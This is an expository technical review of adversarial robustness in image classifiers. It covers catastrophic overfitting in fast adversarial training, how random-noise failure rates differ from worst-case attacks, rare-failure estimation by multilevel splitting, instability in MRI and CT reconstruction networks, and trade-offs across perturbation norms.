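Networks trained with one-step attacks can go from a nearly linear loss to a sharply curved one partway through training. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020), where they tried to speed up adversarial training by using a single FGSM step from a random starting point. The table gives their results on CIFAR10 with a budget of 8, tested with 50 PGD steps and 10 restarts.

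| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random start, step of 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random start, step of 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random start, step of 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The one-step runs took about 12 minutes and the PGD run took 69. The collapse can't be detected from clean accuracy. Wong and colleagues recommended testing the network with PGD on a small batch of training images and stopping training when robust accuracy suddenly drops. With FGSM started from the original image, stopping this way preserved a robust accuracy of 38.9%, but clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

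Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a collapse as it happened. They used gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point η in its ε-ball:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\,\nabla L(x+\eta)\big)\big].$$

The value is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction throughout the ball and about 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. An FGSM-trained network changed within a single pass through the training data, around the 23rd.

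| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so the one-step attack was nearly as good as the longer search. Afterwards, the network had the kind of gradient masking described earlier for one-step training.

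The collapse doesn't require a deep network, since the researchers also produced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which are small patterns of weights applied across the whole image. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified pixel noise. On a clean image, its ReLUs were mostly off, but slight random noise switched nearly half of them on. Suppose 4 of 100 equally weighted units are on for the clean image, 50 are on after noise is added, and 2 are on both times. If the filter dominates the network, the cosine between the gradients with and without noise is 2/√(4 × 50), or about 0.14. Setting the filter to zero raised the measured alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

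Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because training needs perturbations from the whole ball, whereas FGSM produces only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so perturbations from the rest of the ball were not essential.

They argue that a random start helps mainly by shortening perturbations, which keeps them where the linear formula is accurate. A random start followed by a step of 10 and projection gives perturbations about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7. Training with the plain step of 7 gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with the full step of 8, all with early stopping.

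*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different explanation, that random starts help training recover after it begins to collapse. Its experiment used FGSM without random starts but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began, and the network regained its robustness each time. But plain FGSM with shorter steps also worked without early stopping, so recovery aided by random starts can't be the whole explanation. Both papers agree that random starts don't fully solve the problem. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that random starts only postponed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

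A direct remedy is GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method of penalising low alignment. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR10 at every budget they tried, up to 32, but made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone. The results differed on ImageNet, where plain FGSM training didn't collapse at budgets of 2, 4 or 6, but training with random starts collapsed early at 6. The researchers lacked the computing power to repeat that run, so the collapse may have been due to chance.

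### Loss, alignment and steps to failure along a path

Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* records the attack's path step by step on three copies of a network with two convolutional layers. The images come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One copy had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. For each copy, Durgule recorded 20 PGD steps from a single random start for each of 3,000 correctly classified images.

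| Training | Robust accuracy, budget 0.1 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The mean loss rose along similar curves in the two adversarially trained networks and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. These curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust, so we should expect them to be similar. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness because the networks' robust accuracy differs by 60 points, but that difference comes from attacks with a budget of 0.2.

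Gradient alignment differed between the two networks, although the abstract also describes it as similar. At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The second network had the less stable gradient even though it is far more robust at the larger budget. Alignment ignores the gradient's length, and a gradient close to zero can change direction sharply with hardly any effect on the loss. Durgule similarly suggests that training with a larger budget may have flattened the loss near the image. Low alignment is therefore a warning sign only where the gradient is large enough to affect the loss noticeably.

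According to Durgule, the clearest difference between the networks was in steps to failure, the number of updates before the label first changes. The ordinary network usually failed at the first update. The network trained at 0.1 failed at scattered points along the path, and many images kept their label through all 20 steps on the network trained at 0.2. However, the share of images that keep their label is just another form of robust accuracy. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about 85% and 89% of correctly classified images keep their label on these two networks at a budget of 0.1, even with three restarts. Their distributions of steps to failure can therefore differ for at most about 15% of images. The work has one author, one small network design and one recorded path per image, so even a clear separation would need repeating on larger networks.

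The number of steps an attack needs to make a network fail depends on the distance to the boundary and the step size as well as on curvature. Network A has a linear boundary 0.167 away, so a search with steps of 0.05 crosses it at the fourth step. A network that fails later does not necessarily have fewer failures. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a CIFAR10 network with an unusually strong penalty on large weights. Under five PGD steps it kept 7.1% accuracy, against 0.12% for a network without the penalty, but under 100 steps its accuracy fell below 0.1%.

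### Using PGD to trace steep directions

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used PGD to find which input dimensions make a network fragile. They spread the pixels of CIFAR10 images over a larger grid and filled the gaps with a constant value. The inserted pixels never changed during training, so training didn't push the network to be less sensitive to them. Clean accuracy rose from 90.5% to 95.6%, while accuracy under PGD with a perturbation budget of 8 fell from 0.07% to zero.

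Bai and colleagues then reset the inserted pixels in each attacked image to their original constant but kept the changes to the real pixels, and accuracy returned to 88.1%. They conclude that the loss is steep along the inserted dimensions and comparatively flat along the real ones, and that the attack concentrates its budget on the steep dimensions.

The experiment shows that most of these perturbations needed the inserted pixels to work. But an ℓ∞ attack limits each pixel separately, and its sign step ignores how steep the loss is, so it doesn't concentrate the perturbation where the loss is steepest. In the main experiment, inserted pixels make up 96% of the grid, so resetting them removes most of the perturbation whatever the slopes are. The attack also didn't take the reset into account. If an attacker expected the reset, they would change only the real pixels, and the ordinary network's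 0.07% suggests that this could work well.

The result also depends on the layout. Resetting the inserted pixels recovered almost nothing when the spacing of the real pixels matched the stride of the first layer (the distance its filters move between positions). With both set to 2, clean accuracy was still 95.1%, but accuracy after the reset was 0.01%, so a similar gain in clean accuracy can occur without this kind of recovery. The result also varies with the search method. The network that recovered to 88.1% after PGD recovered to only 60.0% after a 10-step run of the basic iterative method and the same reset, so the real pixels look much more fragile under the basic iterative method than under PGD.

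A path samples only a narrow set of directions, all of which led uphill from one start. It misses bends in the loss to either side and any ReLU that would switch on elsewhere in the ball. Restarts add more paths. Lee and Chandrakasan found that starting PGD along an estimated direction of high curvature made the attack stronger for the same number of backward passes. Random probes can measure curvature in all directions, including those an attack would not take. If z is drawn from a standard Gaussian, the average of ‖Hz‖² equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated this sum with 100 random directions per image, computing one extra gradient for each.

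## How common are failures around an input?

Neither the path of an attack nor its success shows what share of the ε-ball fails. An engineer who expects dust or electrical noise needs to know that share, whereas an attacker needs only one failure.

A linear score shows how different these two questions can be. Take a CIFAR10 image, with its 3,072 input numbers, and suppose that the lead of the correct class is a linear function of them in which every weight has size 1. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the worst perturbation moves every input number by the full budget in the harmful direction and reduces the lead by

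$$3072 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 96.$$

Now let each input number move up or down by 8/255 at random. Most of the effects cancel. The average change in the lead is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.7.$$

The random perturbation is the same size as the worst one in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. If the correct class leads by 50, FGSM flips the answer in one step, but random noise would have to shift the lead by almost 29 standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, puts the chance of that below 1 in 10¹⁷⁹. If the lead is 3, random noise flips the answer about 4% of the time. FGSM succeeds in both cases, so its success doesn't show how often random noise would flip the answer.

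In the earlier two-variable example, failures fill about 0.33% of the square, but about 58% of random starts lead to one. That success rate depends on which way the gradients point, not on the size of the failing region. The example counts a loss above 3 as a failure. With a threshold of 2.6, the failing share would be 1.1%, and with a threshold of 3.4 it would be 0.013%. The same 58% of starts would succeed at either threshold, because the gradients lead them all to the corner where the loss is 3.5.

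### How far does noise have to go?

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gave an early theoretical account of how random noise differs from adversarial perturbations. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) then expressed the difference as a ratio of distances.

Let r be the ℓ2 distance from an input to a flat decision boundary in d dimensions. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length r. A step in a random direction typically moves only 1/√d of its length towards the boundary, so random noise has to be about r√d long to reach it, which is about 55r for CIFAR10. The length needed varies with the direction. If the noise can go either way along a random line, half of all lines for CIFAR10 reach the boundary within 82r, and 5% reach it within 28r.

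The paper also covers noise that is partly random. Choose m directions at random and let an opponent pick the worst perturbation that combines them. The nearest failure is then about

$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

away. With 1% of the dimensions, that is only ten times the worst-case distance. Noise that is mostly random can therefore still be dangerous if someone, or some physical process, gets to choose the mixture. As a demonstration, the researchers built a perturbation out of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various positions and sizes. It was too faint to see, but it made a network label the image a pineapple.

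Real decision boundaries curve, but the proof by Fawzi and colleagues covers only boundaries that are practically flat. They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. The proof requires this radius to be at least 5d/m times the distance r to the nearest failure, multiplied by a further factor that is never below 1. For a single random direction on CIFAR10, the radius must exceed 15,000r. If r is 0.2, the radius must be over 3,000, although opposite corners of the whole space of images are only 55 apart.

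The rule seems to hold more widely than the proof guarantees. On four networks for MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet, the researchers searched for the nearest failure to each of 1,000 images, first in all dimensions and then in random subspaces. The average ratio of the two distances was within 10% of √(d/m), even when the subspace had only 1% of the dimensions. They plotted slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat, but didn't calculate the curvature because it is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The smallest subspaces had 1% of the dimensions, so these averages don't test fully random noise. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extended the theory to several kinds of fully random noise and reported that it accurately predicted how image classifiers behaved.

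Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, prove that networks with random weights, fixed depth and sufficiently wide layers are nearly linear over a fairly large ball around any given input. A small step along the gradient therefore very probably flips the sign of the output. The step's length relative to the input is only of the order of 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, and the researchers leave open whether training preserves this near-linearity.

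### From errors in noise to the nearest failure

The same geometry works in reverse. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points towards it matters. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each input number, that part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is then Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t, and solving for the distance gives

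$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use this formula in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to argue that adversarial inputs are unsurprising. Suppose a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR10 image when σ is 0.1. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original, but by the formula, the nearest failure is only 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer. A network that makes occasional mistakes in heavy noise should therefore have failures very near the clean image.

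To test this on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each image had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest failure. On several CIFAR10 and ImageNet networks, most images were close to the line the formula predicts. An adversarially trained CIFAR10 network departed most from that line, with failures further from the images than predicted.

The argument depends on the shape of the failing region. A network could be right everywhere within 5.7 of the image and wrong everywhere beyond. When σ is 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would still fail, but the nearest failure would be 25 times as far away as the formula predicts. Network B from the first section fails in a similar way, all round the edge of the ball. If a thin spike of failures nearly touched the clean image, random noise would almost never hit it, and the nearest failure would be closer than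 the formula predicts.

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for failure regions of any shape but concerns the noisy copies. If a share μ of the copies fail, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. In the example of the network that fails beyond 5.7, a typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from a failure. The theorem sets no such limit for the clean image, where an attacker usually starts. On the five networks that Ford and colleagues tested, the distances PGD found from noisy copies were close to the theorem's limit. But PGD can only overstate these distances, so the true ones may be well below the limit.

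Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network is an exception on real data. It resists PGD far better than an ordinary network but is less accurate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, where it classifies 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network's thresholding of pixel values, which makes its response far from linear.

This exception also limits a quick check that they propose, which is to test whether a defence improves accuracy in Gaussian noise. Several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, brought no such improvement, and all of them had merely hidden their gradients. Failing the test is therefore a warning sign, and the test requires no gradients. But Mądry's MNIST network would fail it too, although most of that network's robust accuracy has survived years of attacks.

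With a flat boundary, the error rate falls very quickly as the boundary moves away from the input. When σ is 0.1, the rate is 1% at a distance of 0.23, about 3 in 10 million at 0.5 and less than 1 in 10²³ at 1. Because the rate is so sensitive to distance, PGD's distance is a poor basis for estimating it. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack on a small network overstated the true distance by roughly 12%. If PGD finds a distance of 0.5 and overstates the true distance by 12%, the true error rate is about 14 times the estimate.

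### Counting failures in random samples

The obvious way to measure the failure probability is to draw N perturbations from the chosen distribution, run the network on each and count the failures. If the true probability is p, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The number of input dimensions doesn't appear in this formula, and the method needs no gradients. For networks A and B, with failure probabilities of 2.5% and 16.7%, 1,000 draws give standard errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 percentage points. These errors are small enough to easily distinguish the two networks, even though PGD returns the same loss for both.

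Rare failures are much harder to count, because estimating p to within about 10% of its value takes around 100/p draws, which is 100 million if p is one in a million. A million draws without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure probability above about 3 in a million, but they wouldn't show that the ball is free of failures.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, get round this with multilevel splitting, a method from the 1950s that breaks a rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. It uses the margin (the highest wrong score minus the correct score) to measure how close each perturbation is to causing a failure:

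1. Draw N perturbations and compute the margin for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest margins, and make the lowest margin among them the new level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N again. Then move each one many times by small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or falls below the level.
4. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the perturbations cause failures.

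The estimated failure probability is 0.1 raised to the number of completed rounds, times the share that fails at the end. If 40% fail after six rounds, the probability is about 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million.

With the paper's main settings of 10,000 perturbations and 1,000 moves, each round takes about 10 million forward passes. Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻²⁰ takes about 20 rounds, or 200 million passes, whereas plain sampling would need 10²⁰ draws on average to find one failure. For a failure probability of 1%, plain sampling needs fewer passes.

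Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had already determined whether each of 500 properties of this network could fail, and 172 could. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest failures. Neither method reported a failure for the other 328 properties. On larger networks, including a CIFAR100 classifier with about 2 million weights, splitting's estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. Its estimates for the rarest failures had no such check.

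The paper also used splitting to follow an MNIST network as it trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.1. Failures within 0.2 became rarer, but those within 0.3 started becoming more common again after about 20 passes through the data. A test that only checks whether a failure exists would miss such a change if the ball contained failures throughout training.

Like PGD, splitting can miss a failing region if the margin doesn't rise towards it, because nothing then guides the surviving samples there. Splitting also needs a cut-off, because otherwise it would never stop on a network with no failures. In the MNIST experiment, any probability below e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, counted as zero. By that rule, the linear score with a lead of 50 counts as having no failures, although a single FGSM step finds one.

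### Getting most perturbations right

Rather than report a failure probability for every image, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, summarise a network by the share of images for which at most a proportion ρ of perturbations fail. They also train networks to increase this share, by drawing random perturbations of each image and lowering the average loss over the worst ρ of them. The table shows their CIFAR10 results, with a budget of 8/255 and uniform noise in the ball.

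| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Images with at most 1% failing perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Worst random perturbations | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The network with the lowest accuracy under PGD performs best in random noise, so ranking these networks by PGD accuracy would put the best one for a noisy camera last.

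The linear example shows how this can happen. Uniform noise in the ball changes the lead with a standard deviation of about 1.0, so a lead of 2.3 is enough to classify 99% of the ball correctly, but classifying all of it correctly requires a lead of more than 96. Robey and colleagues prove a similar result for two Gaussian classes and an ℓ2 ball. They compare the lowest error rate a linear classifier can reach under the probabilistic criterion with the lowest possible error rate on clean inputs. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, but doesn't shrink for ρ = 0.

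They conclude that adversarial training gives up too much accuracy to protect against rare events. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same case and presents the framework as a middle way between accurate but brittle networks and robust but overcautious ones. The theorem can equally be read as showing that the criterion is weak. In high dimensions, a network can classify 99% of the ball correctly with hardly any more margin than it needs for the clean image, and this does almost nothing to stop an attacker.

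The criterion also needs enough draws for the chosen ρ. With 100 draws per image, an image with a true failure probability of 2% has at most one failure about 40% of the time, so it would often wrongly pass a 1% test.

### Do unstable image reconstructions matter in practice?

Researchers in medical imaging disagree about what a successful search implies for ordinary use. An MRI or CT scanner doesn't record an image x directly. It records measurements y = Ax, often far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, and a network f reconstructs the image from them. There is no label to flip, so Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, used a gradient search to find a small change r to the image that makes

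$$\|f(y + Ar) - f(y)\|$$

as large as possible. They tested six published networks, four for MRI and two for CT. On four of the six, they showed barely visible perturbations producing serious artefacts. Some of these looked like plausible anatomy, which a doctor might not recognise as an error. In one test, a small heart-shaped mark that the researchers had added to a brain scan faded from the reconstruction as the perturbation grew.

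The networks differed a lot, and a network that was stable in one way could be unstable in another. The Deep MRI network was highly sensitive to tiny perturbations, but it faithfully reproduced letters and card symbols that the researchers had added to the image. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all such details.

Classical reconstruction methods, which look for an image with a simple structure that fits the measurements, did not produce these artefacts from the same perturbed inputs. This comparison favours the classical methods because the search targeted only the networks. A fair test would run a separate search against each classical method. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, replied that trained networks can be about as stable as classical methods.

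Gottschling, Antun and colleagues trace the instability to the scanner in *The troublesome kernel* (2020; published in *SIAM Review* in 2025). The kernel of A is the set of image changes that leave the measurements unchanged. Two quite different images have almost identical measurements if their difference is close to the kernel. A network that reconstructs both images accurately must therefore change its output greatly when the measurements change only slightly.

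Suppose an image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the scanner records only x₁ + 0.01x₂. The images (0, 0) and (0, 1) give measurements of 0 and 0.01. A network that gets both right must change its output by 1 when the measurement changes by 0.01, so it amplifies errors a hundredfold. A stable method might return (0, 0.5) for both and be wrong by 0.5 each time. If the scanner's own noise is around 0.01, no method can reliably tell the two images apart, and the network that seems accurate will sometimes add a false detail or omit a real one.

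This suggests how both sides could be right. A network can be stable if it reconstructs only the detail that the measurements support, but it becomes less stable if it recovers more detail using what it learned from its training data. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) takes a similar position. It accepts the theoretical evidence that networks can't be both highly accurate and stable, but claims that they can be very robust relative to the noise when the noise is high.

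Gottschling and colleagues also argue that unstable inputs need not be rare. If the network is accurate on every image in a small ball around x, and on another image with nearly the same measurements as x, then it is unstable throughout a ball of measurements around Ax.

However, unstable inputs can be common even when failures are rare. In the linear example, every image with a lead below 96 is vulnerable to an attack, yet at a lead of 50 random noise practically never causes an error. Likewise, a measurement is unstable if some small change to it causes a large error, but random noise may rarely produce that change. In the two-number example, noise always falls along the sensitive direction because the scanner records only one number. A real scanner records thousands, and how much of its noise falls along the sensitive directions depends on the scanner and the network.

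To find out how common failures are for a particular scanner, someone would have to add realistic noise to many measurements and count how often the reconstruction error exceeds a tolerance. Multilevel splitting would suit this because it requires only a number that measures how bad each result is. Antun and colleagues themselves said that large statistical tests might show the artefacts to be infrequent, but they expected this to take a great deal of work because each network produces different artefacts and needs its own tests.

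### When is the worst case the right measure?

A security evaluator needs to know the worst case whenever an opponent can choose the perturbation. A failure probability of 10⁻¹⁷⁹ offers no protection if the opponent can compute a gradient. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method and say that, with an effective adversary, the distance to the closest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

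The failure probability also matters for security when an attacker can't compute gradients but can try repeatedly. If one random variation in a million gets past a spam filter, a spammer who sends a million has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Ford and colleagues point out that a network that makes errors in random noise is already insecure.

A reliability engineer whose system faces random disturbances needs to know the probability of failure, which PGD doesn't provide. If a system classifies 10 million images a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it will make about ten such errors a day. Estimating that probability requires a realistic noise distribution, and uniform noise in an ε-ball seldom resembles sensor noise. If the disturbance stays the same from one image to the next, as with a scratched lens, the system may fail constantly on images from one camera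 and never on images from the others, so the engineer has to sample across cameras as well as images.

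## Does training against the attack make a network stable in every direction?

Adversarial training lowers the loss at only one perturbed copy of each image, x + δ*, where δ* is the perturbation PGD returned, so one might expect the network to become stable in that direction and stay fragile in the others.

Training against the attack penalizes sensitivity in more than the direction of δ*, because δ* is meant to be the worst point in the ball, and limiting the largest loss limits the loss at every other point too. For a linear loss and an ℓ∞ budget, the worst perturbation raises the loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives, so training lowers that sum. Moving sensitivity from one pixel to another doesn't change it. But training can still leave a network unstable at points the search missed and at points outside the ball. Its inner layers may also be unstable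 in ways that don't affect the loss.

### A penalty on the largest response

Roth and colleagues describe the penalty with the operator norm of the Jacobian:

$$\|J(x)\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p=1} \|J(x)\,v\|_q.$$

Here p is the norm that limits the perturbation and q is the norm that measures the change in the scores. If both are ℓ2, the operator norm is the Jacobian's largest singular value. Under the conditions given earlier (a constant Jacobian across the ball, very large steps and a loss that measures the change in scores), adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the operator norm.

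The penalty is data-dependent because it uses the Jacobian at each training image. An older method penalises the largest stretch of each layer's weights, which limits the response for all possible inputs, almost all of which look nothing like an image.

In principle, penalizing only the largest singular value could make a network more sensitive to typical perturbations. Network D from the earlier section has singular values 10, 1 and 1. If training changed them to 6, 6 and 6, the largest response to a perturbation of length ε would fall from 10ε to 6ε, but the root-mean-square response would rise from 5.8ε to 6ε.

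The experiments did not show such a shift. Adversarial training substantially lowered the singular values of the last hidden layer in the CIFAR10 network that Roth and colleagues analysed. The final layer could have compensated by amplifying more, but it can't have compensated fully, because the network also became much more accurate under attack.

They also trained networks with the penalty instead of an attack, tuning its strength so that clean accuracy matched that of adversarial training. Penalising the largest singular value at each image gave the same accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack as adversarial training, and mixtures of the two methods did equally well. The older layer-by-layer penalty hardly changed the singular values or the robustness. These results support the theory even where its strict conditions don't hold.

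Both successful methods also made the network more linear around test images, in random directions as well as adversarial ones. Under random noise, more of the ReLUs stayed on or stayed off. Training made no difference to this last result around points drawn at random from the whole input space. The added stability therefore extended to random directions, but only near real images.

### Just beyond the training budget

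Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at budgets not used in training. At smaller budgets, accuracy was at least as high as at the training budget. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget passed the training value of 0.3.

The thresholds in that network's first layer probably explain the drop. Most MNIST pixels are almost pure black or pure white, and the network ignores pixel values below a threshold. If the threshold were 0.35, raising a black pixel by 0.36 would affect the network, but raising it by 0.3 would not. A slightly larger budget would therefore let the attacker influence hundreds of pixels at once.

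Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that Mądry's network did not do much better than rounding every pixel to black or white. Rounding at 0.5 removes any change smaller than 0.5 to a pure black or white pixel, but the network learns nothing about the shapes of digits from it. Mądry's network also confidently classified unrecognisable images as digits.

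Schott and colleagues built an alternative classifier that learns a separate model of how each digit looks and chooses the digit whose model best fits the image. Mądry's network was more accurate under attack than a version of this classifier that also rounds pixels at a budget of 0.3, but less accurate at 0.35. A small change in the budget can therefore reverse a ranking.

Durgule's network trained at a budget of 0.1 likewise lost most of its accuracy at 0.2. Mądry's MNIST network did worse than an ordinary one on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3. This noise changes about a third of the pixels by more than 0.3, so it also takes the image outside the ball that training covered.

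### Perturbations measured in another norm

The choice of norm in training affects which features a network learns to rely on. For example, one linear score of a 784-pixel image might give every pixel a weight of 0.1, while another gives a single pixel a weight of 10 and ignores the rest. The table shows the largest change in each score per unit of budget. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

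| Score | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget | ℓ1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.1 on every pixel | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Weight 10 on one pixel | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If both scores classified clean images equally well, training against ℓ∞ attacks would favour the second score, and training against ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks would favour the first. So a network can become more stable in one norm by becoming less stable in another.

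Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network still had "quite good accuracy" under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 4.5, which allows changes large enough to confuse a person. Schott and colleagues, however, reported that the smallest perturbations that fooled the network were as small as those for undefended networks, whether measured in ℓ2 or by the number of pixels changed.

Mądry's group ran PGD, while Schott's group tried many attacks on each image and kept the best result. Some of these attacks used no gradients, including one that adds random black and white pixels until the network fails, then restores the original pixels one at a time as long as the network still gets the image wrong.

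Thresholds would explain why PGD did worse. A black pixel has a derivative of zero until it passes the threshold, so the gradient doesn't show that raising it further would help. Yet an ℓ2 perturbation of length 2 can raise 25 pixels by 0.4 each. Raising all 784 pixels by 0.3 takes a perturbation of length 8.4, but might not get any black pixel past the threshold.

Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) confirmed that MNIST networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks mask their gradients from attacks in other norms. Training on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together did not solve this. The resulting network resisted ℓ∞ attacks and appeared to resist the other two, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. Multi-step adversarial training can therefore cause gradient masking, which researchers had thought training on strong attacks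 would prevent.

### Can one network resist several kinds of perturbation?

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of the other d inputs is weakly related to the label and follows a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1.

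Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. A classifier that adds up the weak numbers is right 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.04 cuts its accuracy to 2.3% by shifting every weak number's mean to the other side of zero, but an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 hardly changes the total. A classifier that uses only x₀ has the opposite weakness, because the ℓ1 attack can flip x₀ from 1 to −1 and the ℓ∞ attack can't.

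Combining the two sources of information doesn't help. If y is +1, the ℓ∞ attacker can shift the weak numbers so that they look like those of class −1. If y is −1, the ℓ1 attacker can flip x₀. The two attacked inputs then have the same distribution, so any classifier that is right about one is wrong about the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

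They prove a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ perturbations and small rotations or shifts. A rotation or shift can hide x₀ among the weak numbers by moving it to another position.

Results on real images are less extreme. On MNIST and CIFAR10, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on whichever kind of attack gave the highest loss for each image. Resisting several kinds usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error, compared with networks trained for each kind alone. The true increase may differ, since *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention using restarts, and that restarts could lower the robust accuracies further.

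An attacker can also mix perturbations, for example a smaller rotation with a smaller ℓ∞ change. On CIFAR10, mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts was more effective than choosing the better of the two for each image, so a network that resists each kind separately may still fail when they are combined. Mixing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations had no such advantage.

### Does the sensitivity move elsewhere?

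Rajput (2026) argues in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* that PGD training reduces a network's sensitivity in the attacked direction but shifts it to other directions. The argument is about features that predict the label in training but are irrelevant in use, such as scanner artefacts that happen to accompany a diagnosis. A network that minimises its training loss has to use these features, even under PGD training, so if training makes it less sensitive in the attacked direction, it must remain somewhat sensitive in others.

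Rajput measures the effect with the Trajectory Deviation Index. It uses the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each image inside the network:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{mean distance between embeddings of the same class}}{\text{mean distance between the centres of the classes}}.$$

A lower index means tighter, better separated classes. On a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR10, the index for clean images was 1.093 after ordinary training and 1.353 after PGD training with a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. The PGD figure is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.020, while the ordinary figure comes from one run.

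The index on clean images shows that the classes overlap more in the PGD-trained network's embeddings. It does not measure sensitivity, because it involves no perturbation, and the overlap can increase without any direction becoming more sensitive. A higher index also does not always mean a worse classifier. Virtual adversarial training, a related method that keeps the network's output stable under small attacks, raised the index to 1.276 but also raised clean accuracy from 70.4% to 79.7%.

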